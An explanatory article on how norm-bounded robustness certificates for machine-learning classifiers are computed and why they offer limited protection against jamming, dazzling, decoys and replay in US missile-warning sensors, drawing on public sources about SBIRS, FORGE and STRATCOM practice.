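# Norm-bounded certified robustness and physical sensor spoofing in missile warning

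## How missile warning works and where machine learning enters

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and reporting them to national leaders. The United States does this with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and with large ground radars, which track the missile later in its flight. (The missile warning receiver in an aircraft cockpit is a different kind of system.) An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, so the crews watching the sensors have minutes to decide whether a report is real.

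Software does part of the sorting, and some of it may now use machine learning, meaning programs that derive their rules from recorded examples rather than from an engineer's instructions. Someone who can alter the input to such a program, sometimes only slightly, can often change its output. Computer scientists have responded to this well-known weakness with robustness certificates, which are proofs that a program's output stays the same for every input inside a defined range.

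Suppose a screen in a warning centre shows a launch. A learned program has labelled the satellite data "launch", and a note beside the label reads "certified". The warning officer on duty, who judges whether a sensor report is valid and passes that judgement on, must say whether the certificate rules out deception. An adversary might have jammed a radar, blinded a satellite with light, put up a decoy or played back an old signal. The officer needs to know what the makers of the certificate proved, and whether the sensor's data would have stayed within the range of that proof under any of those acts.

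### Classifiers, adversarial examples and certificates

A classifier is a program that takes a measurement and returns one label from a fixed list, such as launch and no launch, or a dozen missile types. Engineers train a learned classifier by giving it labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match those of the examples. This training does not determine how the classifier will label an input unlike the examples.

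An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. In the usual laboratory case, the attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then mislabels the photograph.

How much the attacker may alter is a matter of assumption, and the name for that assumption is the threat model: a statement of what the attacker is assumed able to do. "The attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than one per cent of full brightness" is a threat model. So is "the attacker can place a hot object anywhere in the sensor's view". A defence that works under the pixel assumption may be worthless against the hot object. (Defence officials also use the phrase for their descriptions of an adversary's missiles, which can make a procurement notice confusing to read.)

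A certificate is a proof, either exact or with a stated probability of error, that the classifier gives the same answer for every input in a defined set, called the certified set. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance of the one the classifier received. Suppose the classifier labels a patch of infrared image "launch", and a certificate covers every patch within 2 units of it on some agreed measure of distance. No change of 2 units or less can alter the label. The certificate does not cover a patch 3 units away, so the label there might be different.

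A norm-bounded certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of the original, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. A classifier that answered "launch" to everything would qualify for a certificate of any size. The distance is also measured from the data the sensor delivered. If spoofing has already altered those data and caused a wrong answer, the certificate guarantees only that further changes within that distance won't change the answer.

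### From a launch to the command centre

The fullest public account of the American system is Strategic Instruction (SI) 534-16, issued on 26 September 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), cautions that a newer text may have replaced the instruction but considers the basic design still relevant. Some of the hardware is gone, since the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, from a series that first flew in 1970, in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

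The first evidence of a launch is the heat of the rocket's plume, which is detected by the infrared sensors of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Some SBIRS satellites are in geosynchronous orbit and others are in elongated orbits. They send their data to relay ground stations, which pass it to the Mission Control Station at Buckley, near Denver. In 2011, crews there from the 2nd and 11th Space Warning Squadrons turned the data into event reports and released them through two channels. Reports of a possible attack on North America went to the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment network. Reports of shorter-range missiles, which threaten troops and allies abroad, went to the Theater Event System, whose users accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground station feed both channels, so a problem in the infrared layer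 can affect both at once.

After the engine burns out, there is no plume to detect, so the system relies on ground radars. These send out pulses and time the echoes to measure the missile's position and speed, which are used to predict its point of impact. SI 534-16 lists early-warning radars at Clear in Alaska and at Cape Cod, newer versions at Thule in Greenland, Beale in California and Fylingdales in England, and one older radar of a different type with the same primary mission.

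Crews then compare the radar track with the infrared report. Dual phenomenology is the practice of seeking confirmation of an attack from two types of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. Two infrared satellites that view the same plume from different angles do not meet this standard, because both respond to the same heat. STRATCOM wants such "stereo" coverage because it locates the missile more accurately.

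Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, state that in the United States an alert follows only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The STRATCOM passages that Hayes quotes describe a less strict practice, in which a sensor operator can notify command centres based on one sensor and two-sensor detection is not always available. STRATCOM rates infrared and radar coverage of a threat area separately, as green at 75 per cent or more, yellow between 25 and 75, and red below 25. The safer reading is that single-sensor reports do reach command centres and that confirmation follows when the second sensor type has the area in view. A certificate on a single infrared classifier would matter most before radar data are available.

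The Missile Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collects the reports. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence organisation, assesses whether North America is under attack. If NORAD cannot make the assessment, STRATCOM does. The assessment goes to the National Military Command Center and ultimately to the president.

Missile warning crews are busy even when nobody is attacking the United States. According to DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (2026), the centre processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches under a commander who left in May 2026 after about two years, which is about ten missile events a day. That period included the war in Ukraine, Iranian salvos against Israel and the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and Hayes notes that a single day of war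 can bring hundreds of missiles. Many of the events crews handle are therefore real launches that pose no danger to North America, and their volume is a large part of the case for automation.

### Detection, discrimination, notification

STRATCOM divides missile warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from the background, which includes aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means deciding whether the detected event threatens the United States or its interests, based on factors such as its location and direction. Notification means telling the command centres, by computer or voice, what happened, where and when.

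"Discrimination" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In missile defence it usually means telling a warhead from a decoy, and Saltini and colleagues use it that way when they write about software for the task. STRATCOM uses it more broadly, for an earlier step that separates threats from harmless events. A test launch that heads out to sea is a real missile but counts as harmless.

According to the same instruction, each role involves a trade-off between performing it well and producing anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". In an invented example, the software examines a million warm spots a day and mistakes one in a million for a launch, so the crew gets one anomalous report a day. A stricter threshold might reduce the error rate to one in a hundred million, or one anomalous report every hundred days,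 but it would also discard the faintest real plumes. No threshold can eliminate both anomalous reports and missed launches unless real launches and background never look alike.

Learned classifiers are well suited to detection (is this warm spot a launch?) and discrimination (what type of missile is it, and where is it going?). The same trade-off applies to them. A certificate does not remove it, because a classifier can label a patch of solar glare "launch" and keep that label across the whole certified set.

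Deception adds a difficulty that glare and aurora do not. Engineers can record natural background for years and work out how often it produces a false report. An adversary picks the signal for its effect and picks the moment too, so a rate measured on natural background says little about what happens under attack. Four kinds of deception matter for the officer's question:

- Jamming adds radio energy to a radar's receiver, so that the wanted echo is harder to find or false echoes appear beside it.
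- Dazzling shines light into an optical sensor, so that some or all of its pixels saturate for a time and stop recording the scene.
- A decoy is a physical object or emitter made to look to the sensor like a missile or warhead.
- Replay presents the system with a recorded or retransmitted genuine signal as if it were new.

Jamming, dazzling, decoys and replay enter the warning chain at different points. Jamming and dazzling act on the sensor itself. With a decoy, the sensor works normally and measures something that is really there. Replay can occur at the sensor or later, in the data links. The warning network filters repeated messages because it deliberately sends each report over both a fast path and a slower, more survivable one, then discards the second copy. This filter is designed to remove the network's own duplicates, not to establish that the event behind a message is new.

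### What the public record shows about learned software

The best evidence of machine learning in American missile warning concerns a ground system called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the Space Force's replacement for the computers and software that process SBIRS data. Its four parts are a framework of hardware and basic software, the data-processing applications that run on it, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and new relay ground stations. The question of learned classifiers almost entirely concerns the processing applications, which turn raw infrared data into events.

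Those applications are in use. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's second delivery, including the mission data processing, for operations, according to an announcement at the time by Space Operations Command, which ran the Space Force's warning squadrons. Three weeks later the developer, SciTec (2025), quoted its executive director, Matt McHugh, as saying that the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that the new processing made the system far more sensitive, able to detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

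Neither official announcement mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning. Space Operations Command wrote of speed, accuracy and protection against cyber-attack. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, described advanced applications for sensor processing and credited SciTec with developing them. The claim therefore rests on SciTec's description of its own product, made ten days after the company announced its sale to Firefly Aerospace. This doesn't make the claim false, but "throughout the stack" doesn't specify which steps are learned, what data SciTec trained them on, or whether a learned program ever assigns the final label or only cleans up the image for conventional software. McHugh's emphasis on sensitivity suggests that machine learning is used in detection, the stage that separates faint signals from the background. If so, the learned components are close to the sensor,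 where dazzling and decoys would affect them first.

It is also unclear how far any of this affects strategic warning. The 11th squadron's acceptance brought the software into the Overhead Persistent Infrared Battlespace Awareness Center, which, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, provides awareness and technical intelligence for theatre-level events. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron runs the round-the-clock strategic mission, which officials call "no-fail". Sodders, writing for Space Systems Command in spring 2025, reported that FORGE would support that mission by early 2027.

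Other reports from the same spring seem to suggest earlier or later dates. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the FORGE framework was already operational at the 2nd, 8th and 11th squadrons. But the framework consists of computers and an operating system, and a squadron can run it without the SciTec processing that came later. Space Operations Command described the 11th as its first unit to employ FORGE, which is hard to reconcile with DefenseScoop's list unless the command meant the processing. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) cited the programme's manager, Lt. Col. Dan Groller, as saying that FORGE will fully replace the old system for strategic warning only once its command-and-control part is in place, which he expected in 2028.

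The three statements are compatible if the 2nd squadron has had new hardware since 2024 or 2025, gets new processing in early 2027 and gives up the old system in 2028. It is less clear whether the new processing is still on schedule. The autumn 2025 announcements neither repeat nor withdraw the 2027 date, and SciTec promised four more operational milestones within 24 months without naming the squadrons. The date is best treated as a plan made in 2025. For the officer at the screen, learned processing is therefore likely in theatre-level infrared work but only expected in the strategic chain.

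FORGE is expanding to take in data from more sensors. Firefly Aerospace says the system now receives data from a wide-field-of-view satellite launched in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. Kratos, another contractor, is connecting FORGE to the ground system for a new set of warning satellites in medium orbit, according to Airforce Technology's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme*. Groller also told Sodders that FORGE would in future take in data from ground sensors, such as the upgraded early-warning radars.

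That last plan bears on dual phenomenology. Comparing an infrared detection with a radar track inside one system should be faster and probably better, but it would also pass two kinds of evidence that rely on different physics through shared software. If one learned model handled both, a flaw in it could undo some of the independence that makes the comparison valuable. None of the officials Sodders quotes describes the design in enough detail to show whether one model would handle both, so that is still a question for the engineers.

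### Tools for the operators

Beyond FORGE, the record consists mainly of intentions. In March 2026 the Space Force set out three tiers of artificial intelligence, from office software for everyone down to tools for a single unit's mission. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* says that examples of the most specialised tier "could include" an application that would help a missile-warning unit immediately determine what type of missile it is tracking. Edwards (2026) left out the "could" when summarising this in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, so a reader of the summary might think the tool already exists. A missile-typing tool would be an obvious candidate for a robustness certificate, since it takes a measurement and returns one label from a fixed list.

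Saltini and colleagues expect machine-learning software to combine data from several sensors, reduce false alarms and distinguish warheads from decoys. They say that much of the system is classified and that they inferred these likely uses from public documents. One of those documents is STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, in which its commander, General Anthony Cotton, described artificial intelligence as central to modernising nuclear command systems and said that humans would always make the final decision on nuclear use.

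Procurement notices are more specific about what the Pentagon wants. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, asked industry for sensors that could track missiles and tell decoys from true threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a second notice, with a deadline of 24 September 2026, for software that should merge radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". The software should work with an analyst making the decision, with a human supervising, or in automated workflows. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Bidders should show significant gains in speed and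 accuracy over existing systems.

None of the requirements Peck reports amounts to a robustness certificate, and he mentions no test against deliberate deception. The official texts on FORGE and on the three tiers of artificial intelligence do not mention certificates either. This is weak evidence about what the Pentagon requires in private, because such a requirement would more likely appear in a contract or a classified test plan than in a press release.

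A confidence score cannot replace a certificate. The score is the model's estimate of how likely its label is to be right for the single input it received. A certificate concerns whether that label would stay the same for every other input in the certified set. A model can label an image with 99 per cent confidence and still label it differently after a tiny, well-chosen alteration.

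## How a norm-bounded certificate is computed

A norm-bounded certificate gives its range as a single number, such as 0.58. The number is hard to interpret without knowing which measure of distance was used, because a change that is small on one measure can be large on another.

### Measuring the size of a change

Take an invented patch of four pixels that read 10, 20, 30 and 40. An attacker alters them to 13, 20, 26 and 40, so the change is +3, 0, −4 and 0. Researchers measure its size in four ways:

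- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, which gives 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4.

L1, L2 and L-infinity are all Lp norms. An Lp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the result, and at infinity the norm equals the size of that change. L0 counts the changed values. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change doesn't double the count, but it is still called one.

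The shape of a norm ball depends on the norm. *SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the ball for a two-pixel input as a diamond for L1, a circle for L2 and a square for L-infinity. The differences grow with more pixels. An attacker who stays within an L-infinity distance of 4 could change all four pixels in the example by 4 each, a change with an L2 size of 8. A certificate with an L2 radius of 6 would cover the original alteration but not this one.

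Image researchers usually scale brightness so that 0 is black and 1 is the maximum. On that scale, a change with an L2 norm of 1 can take one pixel from black to full brightness, shift 100 pixels by about 10 per cent of the range each, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 3 per cent each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

The certified radius is the size of the ball around an input within which the proof holds, and it varies from input to input. Hypothetically, a bright plume might have a radius of 0.9 and a faint one 0.1. The true distance to the nearest input with a different label is usually larger, because most methods prove only a lower limit. Finding the exact distance can be extremely slow. Li and colleagues class the underlying problem as NP-complete, so every known method can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially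 with the size of the network. Practical methods therefore prove a smaller radius, allow a small chance of error, or work only for certain kinds of network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from any trained classifier, called the base classifier. For a given input, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of that input. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so if a warning system displayed the base classifier's label instead, that label would not be certified.

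Cohen and colleagues compute the certificate for one input as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma), the standard deviation of Gaussian, or bell-curve, noise. Make 100 copies of the input, add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and run the base classifier on them. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. The second batch has to be new, because the votes that picked the candidate would give a flattering estimate of its support.
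3. Turn the count into pA, a lower bound on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The votes are a sample, so this step subtracts a margin of error, as a pollster would. Cohen and colleagues set the margin so that the bound is wrong at most once in 1,000 runs.
4. Set pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other label, to 1 − pA.
5. If pA is above one half, report the label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

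The radius, measured in the L2 norm, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ (written PhiInverse in program code) converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Ninety-nine per cent lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations above it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

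Suppose σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then the radius is R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. To reach a pA of 0.99 after subtracting the margin of error, the base classifier has to give the same label to roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. At the same noise level, the radius falls to 0.32 for a pA of 0.9 and to 0.06 for a pA of 0.6.

### Why the formula holds for any base classifier

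The proof uses only the vote shares and requires no assumption about how the base classifier works, whereas most proofs about neural networks depend on the details of their layers.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the input. If an attacker shifts the input, the cloud shifts with it, and some points may land where the base classifier gives a different label. Because the locations of those regions are unknown, the calculation assumes the worst case. Out of all the classifiers that give the candidate label to 99 per cent of the original cloud, it uses the one that would lose the most votes after the shift. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a single flat boundary at right angles to the shift, using an argument close to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two distributions apart.

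In that worst case, a shift of length s moves the cloud s/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the candidate's share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. In the example with σ at 0.25, a shift of 0.25 cuts the share from 99 to 91 per cent, a shift of 0.5 cuts it to 63 per cent, and a shift of 0.58 cuts it to 50 per cent, which ties the vote. Any classifier that starts with 99 per cent of the votes keeps at least the worst-case share at every distance, so a shift shorter than 0.58 can't change its smoothed label.

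The same worst case shows that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares. For every shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed label that changes. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the classifier.

Because the proof makes no demands on the base classifier, engineers can improve it freely. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe a system that passes each noisy copy through an off-the-shelf image generator to strip out the noise, then through an off-the-shelf classifier. The pair counts as one base classifier and the formula still applies. A contractor could in principle wrap smoothing around an existing infrared classifier in the same way, without access to its internal numbers. (Smoothing of radio signals works on the same principle.)

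### The limits of sampling

The certified radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous, because a finite sample can't establish that the winning label's probability is exactly 1. If all n copies get the same label and the allowed error probability is α, the best lower bound on that probability is pA = α^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and an α of 0.001, pA is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which Cohen and colleagues round to 4σ. For a σ of 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95, however robust the classifier is. The ceiling rises slowly with more samples, and a million unanimous votes would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

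Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that smoothing can certify an input that is not robust. They consider even an error rate below 0.1 per cent unacceptable where guarantees must be absolute, and add that reducing it takes significantly more noisy copies. Whether such a rate is acceptable is a matter of policy. The need for more copies is a weaker objection than it sounds, because with unanimous votes, doubling the number of copies cuts the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. A missile-warning classifier's ordinary mistakes would probably be far more common than one in a million, so this source of error is unlikely to matter most.

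Time is a bigger obstacle. In 2019, computing a certificate for one full-size photograph took 110 seconds, but the Pentagon notice that Peck reported allows only five seconds. Newer processors are faster, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the copies can be processed in parallel. But the method still needs tens of thousands of runs, while an ordinary classifier needs one.

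A quicker option is a small vote that gives a label without a radius. With 100 copies, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary photographs. Abstentions fell to 4 per cent with 1,000 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then abstain far more often. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the label from the idealised vote stays the same.

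### Noise against accuracy

In the formula, the radius grows in proportion to σ. But raising σ adds noise that hides features the classifier needs, so the votes become less lopsided and more of them are wrong. The standard metric is certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Smoothing was then the only certified defence anyone had made work there at full resolution. They trained the base classifiers on noisy photographs, because a classifier trained only on clean ones tends to fail on noisy copies. They tested on a sample of 500 photographs. For each radius, the table gives the noise level that worked best.

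| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 0.5, 49 per cent of the photographs were both correctly labelled and certified. The other 51 per cent include wrong labels, abstentions and correct labels with a certified radius below 0.5. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points even with no attack.

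The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A full-size ImageNet photograph contains 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), and adding noise with a σ of 0.25 to each gives a total noise with a typical L2 length of about 97, compared with a certified radius of 0.58 in the worked example. The noise spreads over all 150,528 directions, so only about 0.25 of it lies along the one direction an attacker picks, which is why the radius is a small multiple of σ.

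In missile warning, the tradeoff would most affect the detection of faint signals. SciTec says its new processing detects stealthier threats, whose plumes may barely stand out from the background. Adding noise to the image would reduce that sensitivity.

### Bounds on the network's output

Smoothing uses only the base classifier's outputs, while other methods use its internal structure to calculate which outputs are possible. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

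Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel instead of a single value. It then works out the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "launch" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the range can change the answer. The starting ranges form a box, so the method suits L-infinity balls.

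Interval bound propagation can fail to certify a safe label because it treats numbers that depend on the same inputs as if they could vary independently. Consider an invented network with two inputs, 3 and 1, each of which an attacker can move by up to 0.5. The first layer computes their difference, which lies between 1 and 3, and their sum, which lies between 3 and 5. The last step subtracts the difference from the sum, and the network outputs "launch" if the result is above 0.5. Interval bound propagation subtracts the highest difference from the lowest sum, gets 3 − 3 = 0, and cannot certify the label. Those two extremes cannot occur together, because the first input would have to be 2.5 and 3.5 at once. The first input cancels out, so the result is always twice the second input. It never drops below 1, and the label stays "launch".

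Convex relaxation removes much of this slack. Its most common form bounds each number in the network by linear functions of the inputs rather than by two fixed values. In the example, the first input then cancels, and the lower bound is exactly 1. Some slack remains at ReLU steps whose input could be either negative or positive, because the relaxation replaces the function's bend at zero with a simpler shape that contains it. If the input lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0.

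Branch and bound removes that slack by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the input to the ReLU step is negative and the output is zero, and one where the input is positive and passes through unchanged. The step is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The program checks each case, splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose, and stops when it has proved every case or found an input that changes the label. Given unlimited time, it always reaches one of these two results, but every split can double the number of cases.

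Li and colleagues compare how much computation the methods need for a network of l layers with w units in each. Computation grows as l × w² for intervals, which is about the same as running the network, and as l × w³ for typical linear relaxations. It can grow as 2 to the power l × w for methods that always reach a definite answer. Loose bounds also get looser with every layer, so engineers usually have to account for the bounds when training the network. Cullen and colleagues add that the methods support a limited range of network designs.

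In return, the proof is deterministic and has no sampling error. If the program is correct, no input in the set changes the label. An annual competition provides some evidence about whether the program is correct.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum of 1,600. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, scored 1,566.9, ahead of NeuralSAT at 1,430.2 and PyRAT at 1,228.4. It settled 2,575 cases, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

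α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results, but NeuralSAT had five and another tool, CORA, had two. (These counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one.) The organisers also found that the same input could change the answer on one machine and leave it unchanged on another because of rounding. When they allowed for a tiny rounding difference, NeuralSAT's count rose to 17 and CORA's to 20, while the winner's stayed at zero. A buyer of certified software should therefore ask which tool produced the proof and whether it accounts for rounding on the machine that will run the classifier.

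Competition scores differ from certified accuracies, partly because the α,β-CROWN team removed easily proved cases from three of the image benchmarks it proposed. The benchmarks do show the scale of problem these tools attempt. One uses a small image classifier based on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers. It labels about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly, and the tools must prove that its answers stay the same within an L-infinity radius of 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Two larger networks of an older type have roughly 2.5 and 3.8 million adjustable numbers, and each case has a time limit of 100 seconds.

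### Networks with a built-in limit

If a function has a Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Engineers who know this constant for a network's scores can certify its label with a single division. Delattre and Cao give the L2 radius as at least M/(√2 × L), where M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The formula includes √2 because an attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. For example, if M and L are both 1, the bound is about 0.71.

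This certificate takes by far the least computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, reports that it needs one run of the network, compared with tens of thousands for smoothing. The proof is also deterministic. The hard part is finding a useful value for L. An engineer can always get a safe value by multiplying the constants of the individual layers, but the product is usually much too large. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million, so a score gap of 1 gives a radius of less than a millionth, even if the network as a whole is far less sensitive.

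Designers avoid this by building each layer with a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. A common choice is the orthogonal layer, which rotates or reflects its input, leaving all distances unchanged. The resulting network is less flexible and needs more data and more adjustable parameters to reach the same accuracy. This requirement also rules out the standard form of attention, the central component of transformers, because its sensitivity has no fixed upper limit. Hu and colleagues replaced attention with a step that shifts parts of the image data by one position, which preserves distances exactly, and trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

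For most of the radii that Hu and colleagues tested, these are the best results they report for any Lipschitz method. All radii are in the L2 norm. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and the CIFAR networks were also trained on computer-generated images.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
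| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 categories | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The ImageNet figure at a radius of 1.0 is a large improvement on the earlier Lipschitz result of 14.2 per cent in the same comparison. It is still well below the 37 per cent that smoothing reached in 2019, though that result came from a sample of only 500 photographs. Smoothing has improved since then, and Delattre and Cao credit the version that removes the noise first with the strongest certified results on ImageNet. A buyer who wants a large L2 radius on large images therefore still has good reason to choose smoothing and accept its small, stated chance of error. The Lipschitz network is the better candidate where speed or a deterministic proof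 matters more.

All of these scores come from ordinary photographs. An infrared or radar classifier has different inputs and far fewer categories, so its makers would have to measure its certified accuracy on their own data. They also could not use that figure to determine whether the classifier is right about a single live event whose true label is unknown.

### Why the radius shrinks in large images

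Gaussian smoothing produces an L2 ball of radius R, but a buyer may want an L-infinity guarantee, for example against a disturbance that changes every pixel slightly. The simplest solution is to use the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball. If each of the input's d numbers changes by at most ε, the L2 size of the change is at most ε√d, so the L-infinity radius is R/√d.

The worked radius of 0.58 shrinks to an L-infinity radius of about 0.010 for a small CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 numbers. That is less than three steps on a brightness scale of 255. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, it shrinks to 0.0015, or less than half a step.

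Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) show in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for any p of 2 or more, Gaussian smoothing certifies an Lp radius of R / d^(1/2 − 1/p), where R is the certified L2 radius and d is the input dimension. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the radius is R regardless of input size. For every p above 2, the radius for a given R shrinks as the input grows, and it shrinks fastest for L-infinity, where it is R/√d.

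Kumar and colleagues prove that no other kind of noise can do much better, as long as the noise is symmetric, continuous, and independent and identically distributed across pixels. Their proof considers a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d pixels. The noise in that sum partly cancels out, so it grows only as √d. An attacker who moves every pixel by a small amount in the same direction changes the sum by d times that amount. The larger the input, the smaller the change per pixel needed to stand out from the noise and flip the label. The certificate is computed only from the vote shares, so it has to hold even for a base classifier like this one. In tests on CIFAR-10, the shape of the noise also made almost no difference to the base classifier's accuracy.

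The result applies only to certificates that use just the probabilities of the top two labels, so a method with more information about the classifier might do better. Bound propagation starts from an L-infinity ball and needs no conversion, although it is difficult to apply to large networks. The result also assumes a fixed noise level. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image of the same object can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a larger σ can make up for the larger d. That helps with a photograph of a dog that fills the frame, but a distant plume may cover only a few pixels, and adding more background around it does not make it easier to recognise under noise.

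## Comparing a certified radius with jamming and dazzling

The radius of 0.58 in the worked example is a distance between lists of numbers, whereas radar engineers measure interference as a ratio of powers, in decibels. Converting between the two takes one line of arithmetic, but the result also depends on the strength of the wanted signal and the point in the processing where the certificate applies, neither of which the radius specifies.

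### From a radius to decibels

A digital receiver records the incoming wave as a list of samples, taken many times a second. The sum of the squared samples is the signal's energy, and the L2 norm is the square root of that sum. A disturbance with a tenth of the signal's norm therefore has a hundredth of its power over the same period.

Every 10 decibels (dB) stands for a factor of ten in power, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 in power and a factor of 10 in norm. If the signal has norm S and the certified radius is R, the certificate covers any disturbance that is weaker than the signal by at least

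20 × log₁₀(S/R) dB.

For a hypothetical radar echo with a norm of 10, a certified radius of 0.58 covers interference with up to about one three-hundredth of the echo's power. This corresponds to a jamming-to-signal ratio (the power of the interference divided by the power of the wanted signal) of at most −24.7 dB.

| Interference compared with the echo | L2 norm | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
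| 25 dB weaker | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 20 dB weaker | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Equal power | 10 | 17 |
| 20 dB stronger | 100 | 172 |

Interference outside the radius won't necessarily change the label, because the certificate has to hold against the worst possible disturbance, and most jamming is far from the worst case for a particular classifier. If the echo consists of 256 numbers, the noise that smoothing adds at a σ of 0.25 has a typical norm of 4, which is only 8 dB weaker than the echo. The base classifier in the example still gave the same label to 99 per cent of the noisy copies, so it tolerates random noise about seven times the size of the certified radius. But jamming 20 dB stronger than the echo is 28 dB stronger than the smoothing noise, and the votes provide no evidence about how the classifier behaves at that level.

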